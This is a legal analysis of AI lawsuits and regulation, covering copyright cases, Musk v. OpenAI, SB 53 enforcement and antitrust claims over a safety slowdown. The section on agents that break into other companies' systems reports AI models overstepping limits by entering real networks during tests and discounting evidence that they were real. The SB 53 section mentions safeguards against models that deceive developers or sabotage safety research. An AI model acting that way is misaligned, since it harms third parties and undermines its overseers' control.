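*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, saying they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT and other products. The case is now being coordinated in Manhattan with about a dozen others, including authors' class actions. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the authors pursue claims over ChatGPT's answers as well as its training. He relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). In August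 2026 the court dismissed two of the *Times*'s secondary claims, but its main claim of direct infringement survives.

The news publishers in the proceeding allege infringement of 10.8 million works. If every work qualified for statutory damages and OpenAI lost on all of them, the minimum award would be $8.1 billion and the maximum for wilful infringement would be $1.6 trillion.

Both sides have asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and he had not ruled by early November 2026. The US government filed an amicus brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI then published extracts from 20 supportive briefs and accused the *Times* of wanting "an undeserved payday". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists the contributors, including librarians, law professors and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. Several of the briefs argue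 against market dilution, so Chhabria's suggestion is already influencing a case he is not hearing. OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

The *Times* can afford to wait for a ruling and to appeal if it loses, so its case is the most likely to produce a binding decision on chatbots. But the parties could still settle first through a licensing deal, as record labels have already done with the AI music companies Suno and Udio.

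### Records, licences and the cost of entry

These cases have changed how some companies handle data. Anthropic must destroy its pirated files, and discovery in the lawsuits exposed how it and Meta had obtained their books. Ryan and colleagues, who advise businesses, now tell them to find out where their own and their suppliers' training data came from. Good records would also help a developer check whether a model had been trained on instructions for making weapons or the questions in its own safety tests. None of the rulings requires such a check, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to publish less about their data.

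Discovery in a copyright case also focuses on where the books came from rather than what the model can do. The public may wait a long time even for information about the books, since some of the *Bartz* filings stayed sealed until January 2026. When objectors asked Martínez-Olguín to order the deletion of Anthropic's models or make Claude name its sources, she said these requests went beyond the settlement.

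The suits' effect on the cost of entry depends on which judge's reasoning prevails. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer can buy print books and scan them. At a hypothetical $20 each, half a million books would cost $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. If courts required licences at the settlement's price of about $3,000 a book, the same collection would cost $1.5 billion. Ryan and colleagues think the settlement may become a starting point for such prices, although Anthropic was paying for piracy, not buying a licence. High prices could slow AI development and leave regulators with fewer companies to supervise. They could also entrench the richest developers, whose models are usually the most capable, without making those models safer.

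## Lawsuits over frontier AI development and the laws that govern it

Law firms could afford to sue Anthropic because copyright law sets damages for each copied book. But litigants or their donors pay for most lawsuits over how companies build frontier AI (the most capable models) or how states regulate it, because no statute sets damages for training a dangerous model, and most people who fear these models have not yet suffered a loss that a court could measure.

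### LASST and its donor

Tyler Whitmer spent more than 15 years at the commercial law firm Quinn Emanuel and now runs Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), LASST is the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to safe AI development.

So far LASST has mostly tried to influence other people's cases. On its fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, the group explains that it follows court rulings to find cases where an amicus brief might help and precedents it could use in future suits. Its examples include *Garcia* and *Mobley v. Workday*, which it describes as a holding about AI agents, though the "agent" in that case was Workday, a software company that screened job applicants for employers. LASST also reads corporate filings, and found that Elon Musk's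 company xAI had quietly stopped being a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider the public interest as well as profit. It also set up a legal fund for AI safety whistleblowers, which the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* lists as inactive.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, is one of LASST's donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends that he give the group $150,000, of which $50,000 depends on matching gifts from others. The fund recommended $278,000 in an earlier round. The 2025 sum is about 4% of what three law firms spent on *Cipollone*, enough for briefs and research but not for a major trial.

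The same list includes recommended grants of $516,000 to Encode, a campaign group that supported Musk in court, and $468,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, which advised Megan Garcia's lawyers. Tallinn therefore supports at least three groups that try to shape AI litigation. The grants are for general support, and no public evidence suggests that he picks the groups' cases.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

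OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Elon Musk helped found it and gave it $38 million. He left the board in 2018 after his co-founders refused to give him control, and the next year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. Musk launched xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. He argued that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, had breached a charitable trust by using his donations for a purpose he had not agreed to, and that Microsoft had helped them.

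In December 2024 Encode filed an amicus brief, written with LASST's help, supporting Musk's request to halt OpenAI's planned restructuring. The judge denied the request. LASST says the brief still succeeded because it presented a quarrel between billionaires as a question of public safety.

State attorneys general normally enforce a charity's purpose, and members of the public usually lack standing to sue. Musk had donated through an intermediary, and OpenAI argued that he therefore could not sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026. She reasoned that accepting it would leave many charitable trusts without anyone to enforce them, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). She also cited a private note from 2017 in which Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit,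 and that if they became a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie".

Musk asked for up to $150 billion, to be paid to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation rather than to him. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. A safety campaigner might have sought much the same remedies, but they would also have crippled the main competitor of Musk's own company, xAI.

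The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, because he had known for more than three years about the conduct he complained of. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him.

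The court therefore heard three weeks of evidence without ruling on whether OpenAI's founding promises were binding. A donor who had learned of the changes later might have got such a ruling. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because "creating a precedent to loot charities" would damage charitable giving, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The trial ruling set no such precedent, since it concerned only his delay in suing. The appeals judges would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late before they could consider the question about charities, and appeals courts seldom overturn well-supported factual findings.

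The attorneys general of California and Delaware got further without a trial. OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure, and its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. LASST helped organise a coalition that urged them to intervene. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept control. LASST takes some of the credit and may deserve it, but the officials' power to go to court probably mattered more than the coalition's letters.

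### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Encode's brief led to a subpoena from OpenAI. A party to a lawsuit can use a subpoena to demand documents from people outside the case, and in 2025 OpenAI used its dispute with Musk to subpoena several of its critics. A sheriff served Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, at his home. OpenAI asked who funded Encode and whether it had been in contact with Musk. Calvin says the company also demanded his communications with legislators and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had helped draft.

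The Midas Project, a small watchdog that had criticised the restructuring, received a nearly identical demand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode either.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side in court, and that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. That is a fair reason to ask about Musk's money, particularly after Gawker spent years fighting Hulk Hogan without knowing that Peter Thiel was paying for Hogan's lawsuit. It doesn't explain why OpenAI needed a campaigner's messages to legislators about a safety bill,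 since those messages had little to do with whether the company had broken a promise to Musk.

Such a demand can heavily burden a small group, which must search its files or pay a lawyer to object. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury its critics in paperwork while the attorneys general considered the restructuring, though he had no proof. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power". Funders of unpopular causes have some constitutional protection. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members, because exposure could frighten people away.

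### A suit over harm that has not happened

Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii-based scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years trying to persuade the state's legislators to regulate AI. After their bills failed, he sued OpenAI in federal court in 2025. He asked for a temporary order barring the company from deploying ChatGPT in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had itself called for. One was to spend 20% of its computing power on research into controlling advanced AI, which OpenAI had promised to do before abandoning the commitment.

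In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance. Families in the suicide cases use most of the same theories, but they are suing over a death. Hunt cites jobs that Hawaii might lose within five to seven years, the misuse of its cultural knowledge, and the danger AI poses to everyone. He notes that the Ninth Circuit has allowed suits over dangerous design, but in *Lemmon*, its ruling on Snapchat's speed filter, three young men had already died.

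Federal standing rules are a serious obstacle to this kind of claim. *Spokeo* and *TransUnion* require a concrete injury. A plaintiff who seeks an order to prevent harm, as Hunt did, can rely on a future injury if it is imminent and substantial. A forecast of economic harm over the next seven years is unlikely to qualify. A catastrophe would be substantial, but Hunt would have to show that it was imminent and that OpenAI would cause it. He also shares the risk with everyone else, and federal judges usually leave such general grievances to elected politicians.

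The plaintiff must also show that the order would help. Blocking ChatGPT in Hawaii would do little to protect residents if a future model escaped human control in California. A nationwide order would avoid that problem, but a judge would be even less willing to grant one to a single worried resident.

OpenAI first responded with a different argument, that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Hunt replied that neither had acted. His frustration is understandable, but his proposed order would have required a judge to supervise OpenAI's research budget and governance. A state government might be a better plaintiff for this kind of claim. In 2007 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over climate change, partly because it was a state and partly because it was losing coastline to rising seas.

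### The Midas Project and SB 53

California's SB 53 avoids some of these problems by making a company's own safety plan enforceable. Since January 2026, it has required large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophes, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Enforcing the law requires proof that the company broke its own rules or misled the public about them, but not that a catastrophe is coming.

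In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first time it had given any model that rating. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards at that rating against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

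OpenAI replied that it had obeyed the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI thought GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Calvin had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

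The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument about timing. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have rewritten the unclear passage before the release. A company's rules will not restrain it much if it can decide what they mean in its report on the model they are supposed to cover. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI broke the law, because a court might accept its reading of the passage.

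The Midas Project could not take the question to court itself, because only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53, which run up to $1 million per violation. Anyone can send him a complaint, but he can ignore it, and a watchdog cannot force him to act or appeal his decision. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. He has not announced any action against OpenAI over the model.

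Texas relied on its attorney general in the same way to enforce its biometric privacy law, and companies there went more than a decade without a suit. Legislators have a reason to accept the risk of weak enforcement, since private suits over every alleged breach might lead companies to write vaguer safety plans. SB 53 makes one exception by letting employees sue a developer that punishes them for reporting certain dangers. If they win, a court can order the developer to pay their legal fees. The first private case under SB 53 may therefore come from a whistleblower.

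### xAI and the states

A company that dislikes an AI law can get into court much more easily than Hunt or the Midas Project. It usually has standing to challenge a law that applies to it, often before anyone tries to enforce that law. If the judge refuses to suspend the law with a preliminary injunction, the company can appeal immediately. But in *Garcia*, Character Technologies had to ask the judge for permission to appeal early, and the judge refused.

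xAI used this route against California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used for training. They do not have to release the data or reveal source code. xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that disclosure would expose its trade secrets. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

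In *Reno v. ACLU*, campaigners used the First Amendment to stop the government from restricting online speech. xAI is relying on the related principle that the government generally cannot force people to speak. The Supreme Court relaxed that principle for sellers in *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state can usually require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

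LASST and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed an amicus brief arguing that *Zauderer* covers the California law. They compared the summaries to ingredient labels, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). They also pointed out that xAI had already complied without apparent harm to its business. In July 2026 California told the Ninth Circuit that transparency was "an important governmental interest", as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

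xAI can reply that a report on training data is not an advertisement, and that the state has chosen the facts it must reveal during a heated public argument about copyright and bias. It also has a helpful precedent from another Musk company. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for X, formerly Twitter, against a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled such things as hate speech and misinformation. Musk's companies are repeat players in Galanter's sense, and the first case can now help the second.

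The analogy is weak, though, because X had to explain its judgments about controversial speech, whereas an AI developer has to say where its data came from. xAI has also picked an awkward law for a test case, since complying is such a small burden. But if xAI won and the Ninth Circuit treated ordinary facts about an AI model as fully protected speech, developers would also have a strong argument against SB 53's requirement that they publish their safety plans.

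Colorado's AI law was a better target for xAI. As passed in 2024, it required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. xAI argues under the First Amendment that a developer makes an editorial choice when it decides how a model should answer, so a duty to remove bias forces the developer to adopt the state's view of fairness. The law's defenders can reply that refusing someone a loan is conduct, not speech. Banks and employers have had to obey discrimination laws for decades, even though they announce their decisions in words.

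The reply is convincing for software that scores job applicants but less so for a chatbot that discusses politics. The statute already reflected that difference by generally excluding chatbots that only answer questions, as long as their terms of use banned discriminatory content.

The Justice Department supported xAI in the Colorado case. In December 2025 President Trump had told the department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and his order singled out Colorado's. The department therefore resembles an ideological funder, but it also has a large staff of lawyers and unusual credibility with judges. It could also argue that Colorado was treating people unequally, because the state's law did not count efforts to increase diversity as discrimination.

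### Subscribers sue over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide.

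Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that a coordinated slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs are asking for an injunction and triple damages.

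The four plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, whereas antitrust plaintiffs usually have to search for secret emails. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

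The companies could argue that agreeing in public that an industry should slow down is not necessarily a commitment to do so. The First Amendment also protects joint appeals for regulation, and the plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. Good intentions would be a weaker defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

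Proving damages will also be difficult, since nobody knows how good the chatbots would have been without the alleged agreement. The sums could still interest a contingency-fee firm. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less for six months. Each subscriber loses $6, for a total of $60 million, which triple damages would raise to $180 million. A subscriber who can prove even a $6 loss has the kind of concrete injury that Hunt lacked. Standing rules therefore make it easier to sue over AI improving too slowly than over the danger it may pose.

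The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, nevertheless presents the case as a defence of safety. He told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled safety through "private self-serving agreements". His concern about unaccountable companies is reasonable, but an injunction would not create a public regulator to replace their agreement. Each company could still slow down alone, but would risk losing customers to the others. Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption.

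As of early December 2026, no ruling in *Buist* had been reported. It is not publicly known whether anyone besides the lawyers is paying for the case. The court's disclosure rule for proposed class actions should reveal any investor with a financial stake in it, but might not reveal a donor who wants no share of the proceeds.

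## Which AI harms are likely to set the first precedents

A harm cannot produce a precedent until an identifiable plaintiff has suffered it or is about to. The subscribers suing over an AI slowdown can each claim a few dollars of lost value, whereas Tamlyn Hunt, who feared a catastrophe, had not yet lost anything. Judging by the earlier cases, it also helps to have a legal claim that courts recognise, proof of causation, damages large enough to pay for the case, a defendant who can afford them, a backer, and at least one party that refuses to settle.

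### Conditions that help and conditions that conflict

A plaintiff is the only thing a precedent-setting case must have. The ACLU in *Reno* and Max Schrems in Ireland sought no damages. New Mexico won $375 million from Meta without proving that Instagram had made any particular child ill. Thomson Reuters got an appellate precedent against Ross even though Ross had closed years earlier. Kenneth Zeran had no known backer and lost, but his case shaped internet law for decades.

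Some of the conditions also conflict. A strong claim for large damages against a rich company attracts lawyers, but it also gives the company good reason to settle. Anthropic settled *Bartz*, over pirated books, for $1.5 billion, and Character Technologies settled *Garcia* before an appeals court could rule. Settlement was less likely in most of the cases that did make appellate law. Zeran and Matthew Herrick lost early and could appeal at once, the ACLU wanted a rule more than money, and Ross had little to offer in a settlement. A harm can therefore lead to thousands of lawsuits but few precedents, as smoking did, and a weak claim may reach an appeals court before a strong one.

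### What federal judges have written about AI

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) has the best count of AI rulings so far. Yu, Hutson and two colleagues searched a government archive of federal court opinions for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept those that used the search term in the first ten pages. They found 727 opinions up to April 2026 and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559. They developed seven subject categories by hand on small batches, then used GPT-5 to sort the rest. Two people checked 50 of GPT-5's classifications, and agreement was high.

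Of the 559 remaining opinions, 217 concern the use of AI in legal proceedings, typically by someone who submitted a document that a chatbot had written. The other 342 concern intellectual property (135), consumer protection (86), data protection (43), harmful conduct (38), discrimination and fairness (22) and anti-competitive behaviour (18). Intellectual property accounts for 39% of these 342, though many of the intellectual property opinions are ordinary disputes over patents and trade secrets. The opinions on harmful conduct include one about a company that allegedly used another company's AI service without paying. Only 44 of the 342 concern generative AI, and 25 of those date from 2025.

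Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse. The incident category closest to intellectual property contained two incidents. Discrimination accounted for 147 incidents but only 22 opinions. Another 261 incidents, about a quarter of the total, were system failures, which had no matching category of opinion. They conclude that court outcomes depend more on which harms existing law recognises than on where AI causes harm.

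The comparison supports them, but part of the gap for system failures comes from how cases are classified. The database sorts incidents by what went wrong with the technology, while courts sort disputes by legal claim, so a suit over a malfunctioning robot could appear under harmful conduct or consumer protection. One person matched the two sets of categories, and someone else might have matched them differently.

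The study also covers only written federal opinions. It leaves out cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion and nearly all state-court suits, including the coordinated ChatGPT cases (JCCP 5431) and the K.G.M. trial. One long lawsuit can produce several opinions, and the search would miss opinions that mention only an "algorithm". The counts are better evidence of what plaintiffs could bring in federal court in the past than of what courts will decide next.

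### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and every employer turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in San Francisco. He relies mainly on disparate impact, a rule against hiring practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. Yu and Hutson suggest that the need to prove intent helps explain why discrimination makes up a smaller share of court opinions than of reported incidents. Proving intent is an obstacle in constitutional claims, but federal employment statutes often let plaintiffs sue without having to prove it.

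Workday argued that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin held in 2024 that a supplier can be liable as its customers' "agent" if they delegate screening to it. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had supported that view in an amicus brief, Ryan and colleagues report. The government is unlikely to support such plaintiffs again soon, because President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to stop giving priority to disparate impact claims.

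In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claims against Workday to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she ruled that California's anti-discrimination law could cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly violated it from its California headquarters. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people by relying on signs of disability, such as gaps in their work history.

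Causation may be harder to prove. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to reject classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age because the data lacked it. Workday also says applicants report the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature, which 112 employers had done and nearly 500 had not.

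That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, since most job applicants are rejected anyway. It would be more useful to know whether older applicants did worse than younger ones where the features were on. If nobody has the data to determine that, the plaintiffs have a serious problem.

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Either side can ask the Ninth Circuit for immediate review of her decision on the classes, so the first appellate ruling in *Mobley* may concern whether applicants can sue together rather than whether the software discriminates. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that the federal age discrimination statute allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. If the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mobley*, the Supreme Court would have a reason to take the case.

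Few similar cases exist, although surveys suggest that more than 80% of American employers use AI in hiring. Many applicants never learn that software assessed them, according to experts cited in Claims Journal. Employers can also settle when the evidence is unusually clear, as the tutoring company iTutorGroup did in 2023. It paid $365,000 after the EEOC sued it for programming its software to reject older applicants.

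The plaintiffs in a suit against Eightfold AI, another hiring company, argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so applicants had a right to be told about them. They do not have to prove bias to win on this claim. At the Act's minimum damages of $100 for a wilful violation, a million applicants would be owed $100 million. Applicants whose scores reached an employer would also resemble the 1,853 people who had standing in *TransUnion*. If courts accept this argument, lawyers will have more reason to sue companies for keeping scores secret than for scoring applicants unfairly.

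### False statements by chatbots

Defamation is an old and well-understood claim, but a large loss is often hard to prove. American courts had at least six AI defamation cases by November 2025, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025).

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that the answer could not reasonably be understood as fact in the circumstances, given ChatGPT's warnings about accuracy. Ryan and colleagues think the ruling is narrow, because the journalist knew the answer was false and never published it.

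Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, has much more favorable facts. It says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. Customers cancelled contracts, and a jury could put a value on those losses much more easily than on a damaged reputation. The company tried to correct the error with Google's own tools but failed. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

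The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot, the predecessor of Gemini, invented sexual assault accusations against him and linked him to a white supremacist. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026). *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Leonard, 2026) explains that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions for later. One is Starbuck's claim that Google deliberately biased its model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Adams would not rule that out before discovery, but he will need better evidence because chatbots often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

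Starbuck may want a public victory more than most plaintiffs do, but he settled a similar suit against Meta in 2025, when the company agreed to take his advice on political bias in its AI. As a public figure, he will probably also have to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the risk. It is unclear how that test applies to a sentence that no employee read before the user did. Wolf River could argue that its complaints put Google on notice.

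Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google is raising a broader defence in an Illinois case, arguing that its disclaimers stop ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact. If courts accept this argument, most AI defamation claims will fail. But Google puts these summaries above every other search result, so it presumably expects people to rely on them.

In June 2026 a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews that tied two publishers to scams. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words because the linked sources did not contain the claims. Google is contesting the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). The ruling does not bind American judges, but plaintiffs' lawyers can borrow its reasoning.

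### Agents that break into other companies' systems

In 2026, AI models from several companies entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar incidents.

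It is unclear whether any of the affected companies has sued. Ryan and colleagues' survey of AI litigation lists no such case, but it came out in late August, before some of the incidents became public.

A victim would have unusually good evidence, since the developers have admitted the intrusions and should have logs of what the models did. The legal claim is less certain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, lets a victim sue if it lost at least $5,000, and the cost of investigating the intrusion counts toward that amount. But the access must be intentional, and the people running these tests apparently did not mean to reach real companies. The Act also bars suits over negligently designed software. State negligence law often excludes purely financial losses, and the California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted use of a computer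 system is not trespass unless it damages the system or impairs how it works.

Both sides also have a financial reason to settle quietly. Suppose an intrusion costs the victim $300,000 in investigation and repairs. A developer would gladly pay that to avoid discovery about its safety testing, and the victim would have little reason to spend several times as much on a lawsuit. If an agent stole customer records or shut down a hospital, the losses would be much larger and many more people could sue.

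Lawsuits between rival businesses may produce a ruling about agents sooner. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under the same federal Act, alleging that its shopping agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity intended its agent to use those accounts, so Amazon does not face the same difficulty over intent. Both companies have a lasting interest in the rule, and either could immediately appeal a decision on a preliminary injunction. But the ruling would mainly settle whether a customer can authorise an agent that the website has banned, not who pays when a model breaks into a system by mistake.

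### How the harms compare

| Harm | Plaintiff | Recognised claim | Provable causation | Enough damages | Solvent defendant | Backer | Party that may refuse to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Biometric privacy | Yes | Yes | Hardly needed | Yes | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| Chatbot self-harm | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
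| Violence aided by a chatbot | Yes | Partly | Difficult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Hiring discrimination | Often unaware | Yes | Difficult | For a group | Yes | Yes | So far |
| Defamation | Yes | Yes | Varies | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Agents' intrusions | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Hardly needed | Unlikely |
| Catastrophic misuse | Only afterwards | Partly | Difficult | Yes | Doubtful | Likely | Unclear |

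Claims over training data have the best overall prospects of setting an early precedent, although the copying injures nobody physically. Claims over catastrophic misuse have the worst prospects. If an attack killed 10,000 people, claims of $5 million each would total $50 billion, which could bankrupt a developer, and the developer's lawyers would blame the attacker. People who sued before an attack because they were at risk would have the same trouble with standing as Hunt.

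The conditions also favour suits over some harms that get little attention in debates about AI safety. Ryan and colleagues describe many suits accusing businesses of letting their website chatbots share visitors' conversations with outside vendors. California's wiretapping law provides damages of $5,000 per violation, so these suits have much the same financial appeal as BIPA claims over fingerprints.

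### Likely order and dates

The dates below are estimates, except where a ruling already exists. The order reflects how soon an appeals court is likely to rule on liability itself.

| Rank | Harm | First verdict | First appellate ruling | First supreme court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biometric privacy | 2022 | 2019 | 2019 (Illinois) |
| 2 | Training data | 2027–28 | 2026; generative AI 2027–28 | 2028 or later (US) |
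| 3 | Chatbot self-harm | 2028 | 2027–29 | 2029 or later (state) |
| 4 | Violence aided by a chatbot | 2028–29 | 2028 | 2029 or later |
| 5 | Defamation | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2028–29 (state) |
| 6 | Hiring discrimination | 2028 or later | 2028–29 | 2029 or later (US) |
| 7 | Agents' intrusions | After 2029 | After 2029 | After 2030 |
| 8 | Catastrophic misuse | After an event | After an event | After an event |

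Biometric privacy harms are likely to set the first precedents because courts have had years to rule on claims under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). In the first BIPA case to reach a jury verdict, in 2022, jurors found that the railway company BNSF had broken the law 45,600 times.

The Third Circuit has already ruled on training data in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, but Ross's search engine did not generate text. *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and the authors' case against Meta are the most likely to produce a ruling on chatbots. Ross has until about the start of March 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to hear its case. If the justices agreed that spring, they would probably decide it by the middle of 2028. However, they turn down most requests and may prefer to wait until another appeals court has ruled on a generative model.

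The first verdict on a generative AI product's harm to a person will probably come from a suicide or defamation case. In the social media litigation, 41 months passed between the start of the coordinated proceedings and the K.G.M. verdict. At that pace, the ChatGPT cases coordinated in February 2026 would produce a verdict in mid-2029. A verdict in 2028 seems more likely, because the lawyers can reuse arguments from the social media trials and the chat logs record what each user read. Wolf River's defamation case is smaller, with one plaintiff, and could reach trial sooner. Either estimate could be wrong by years if defendants keep settling just before trial.

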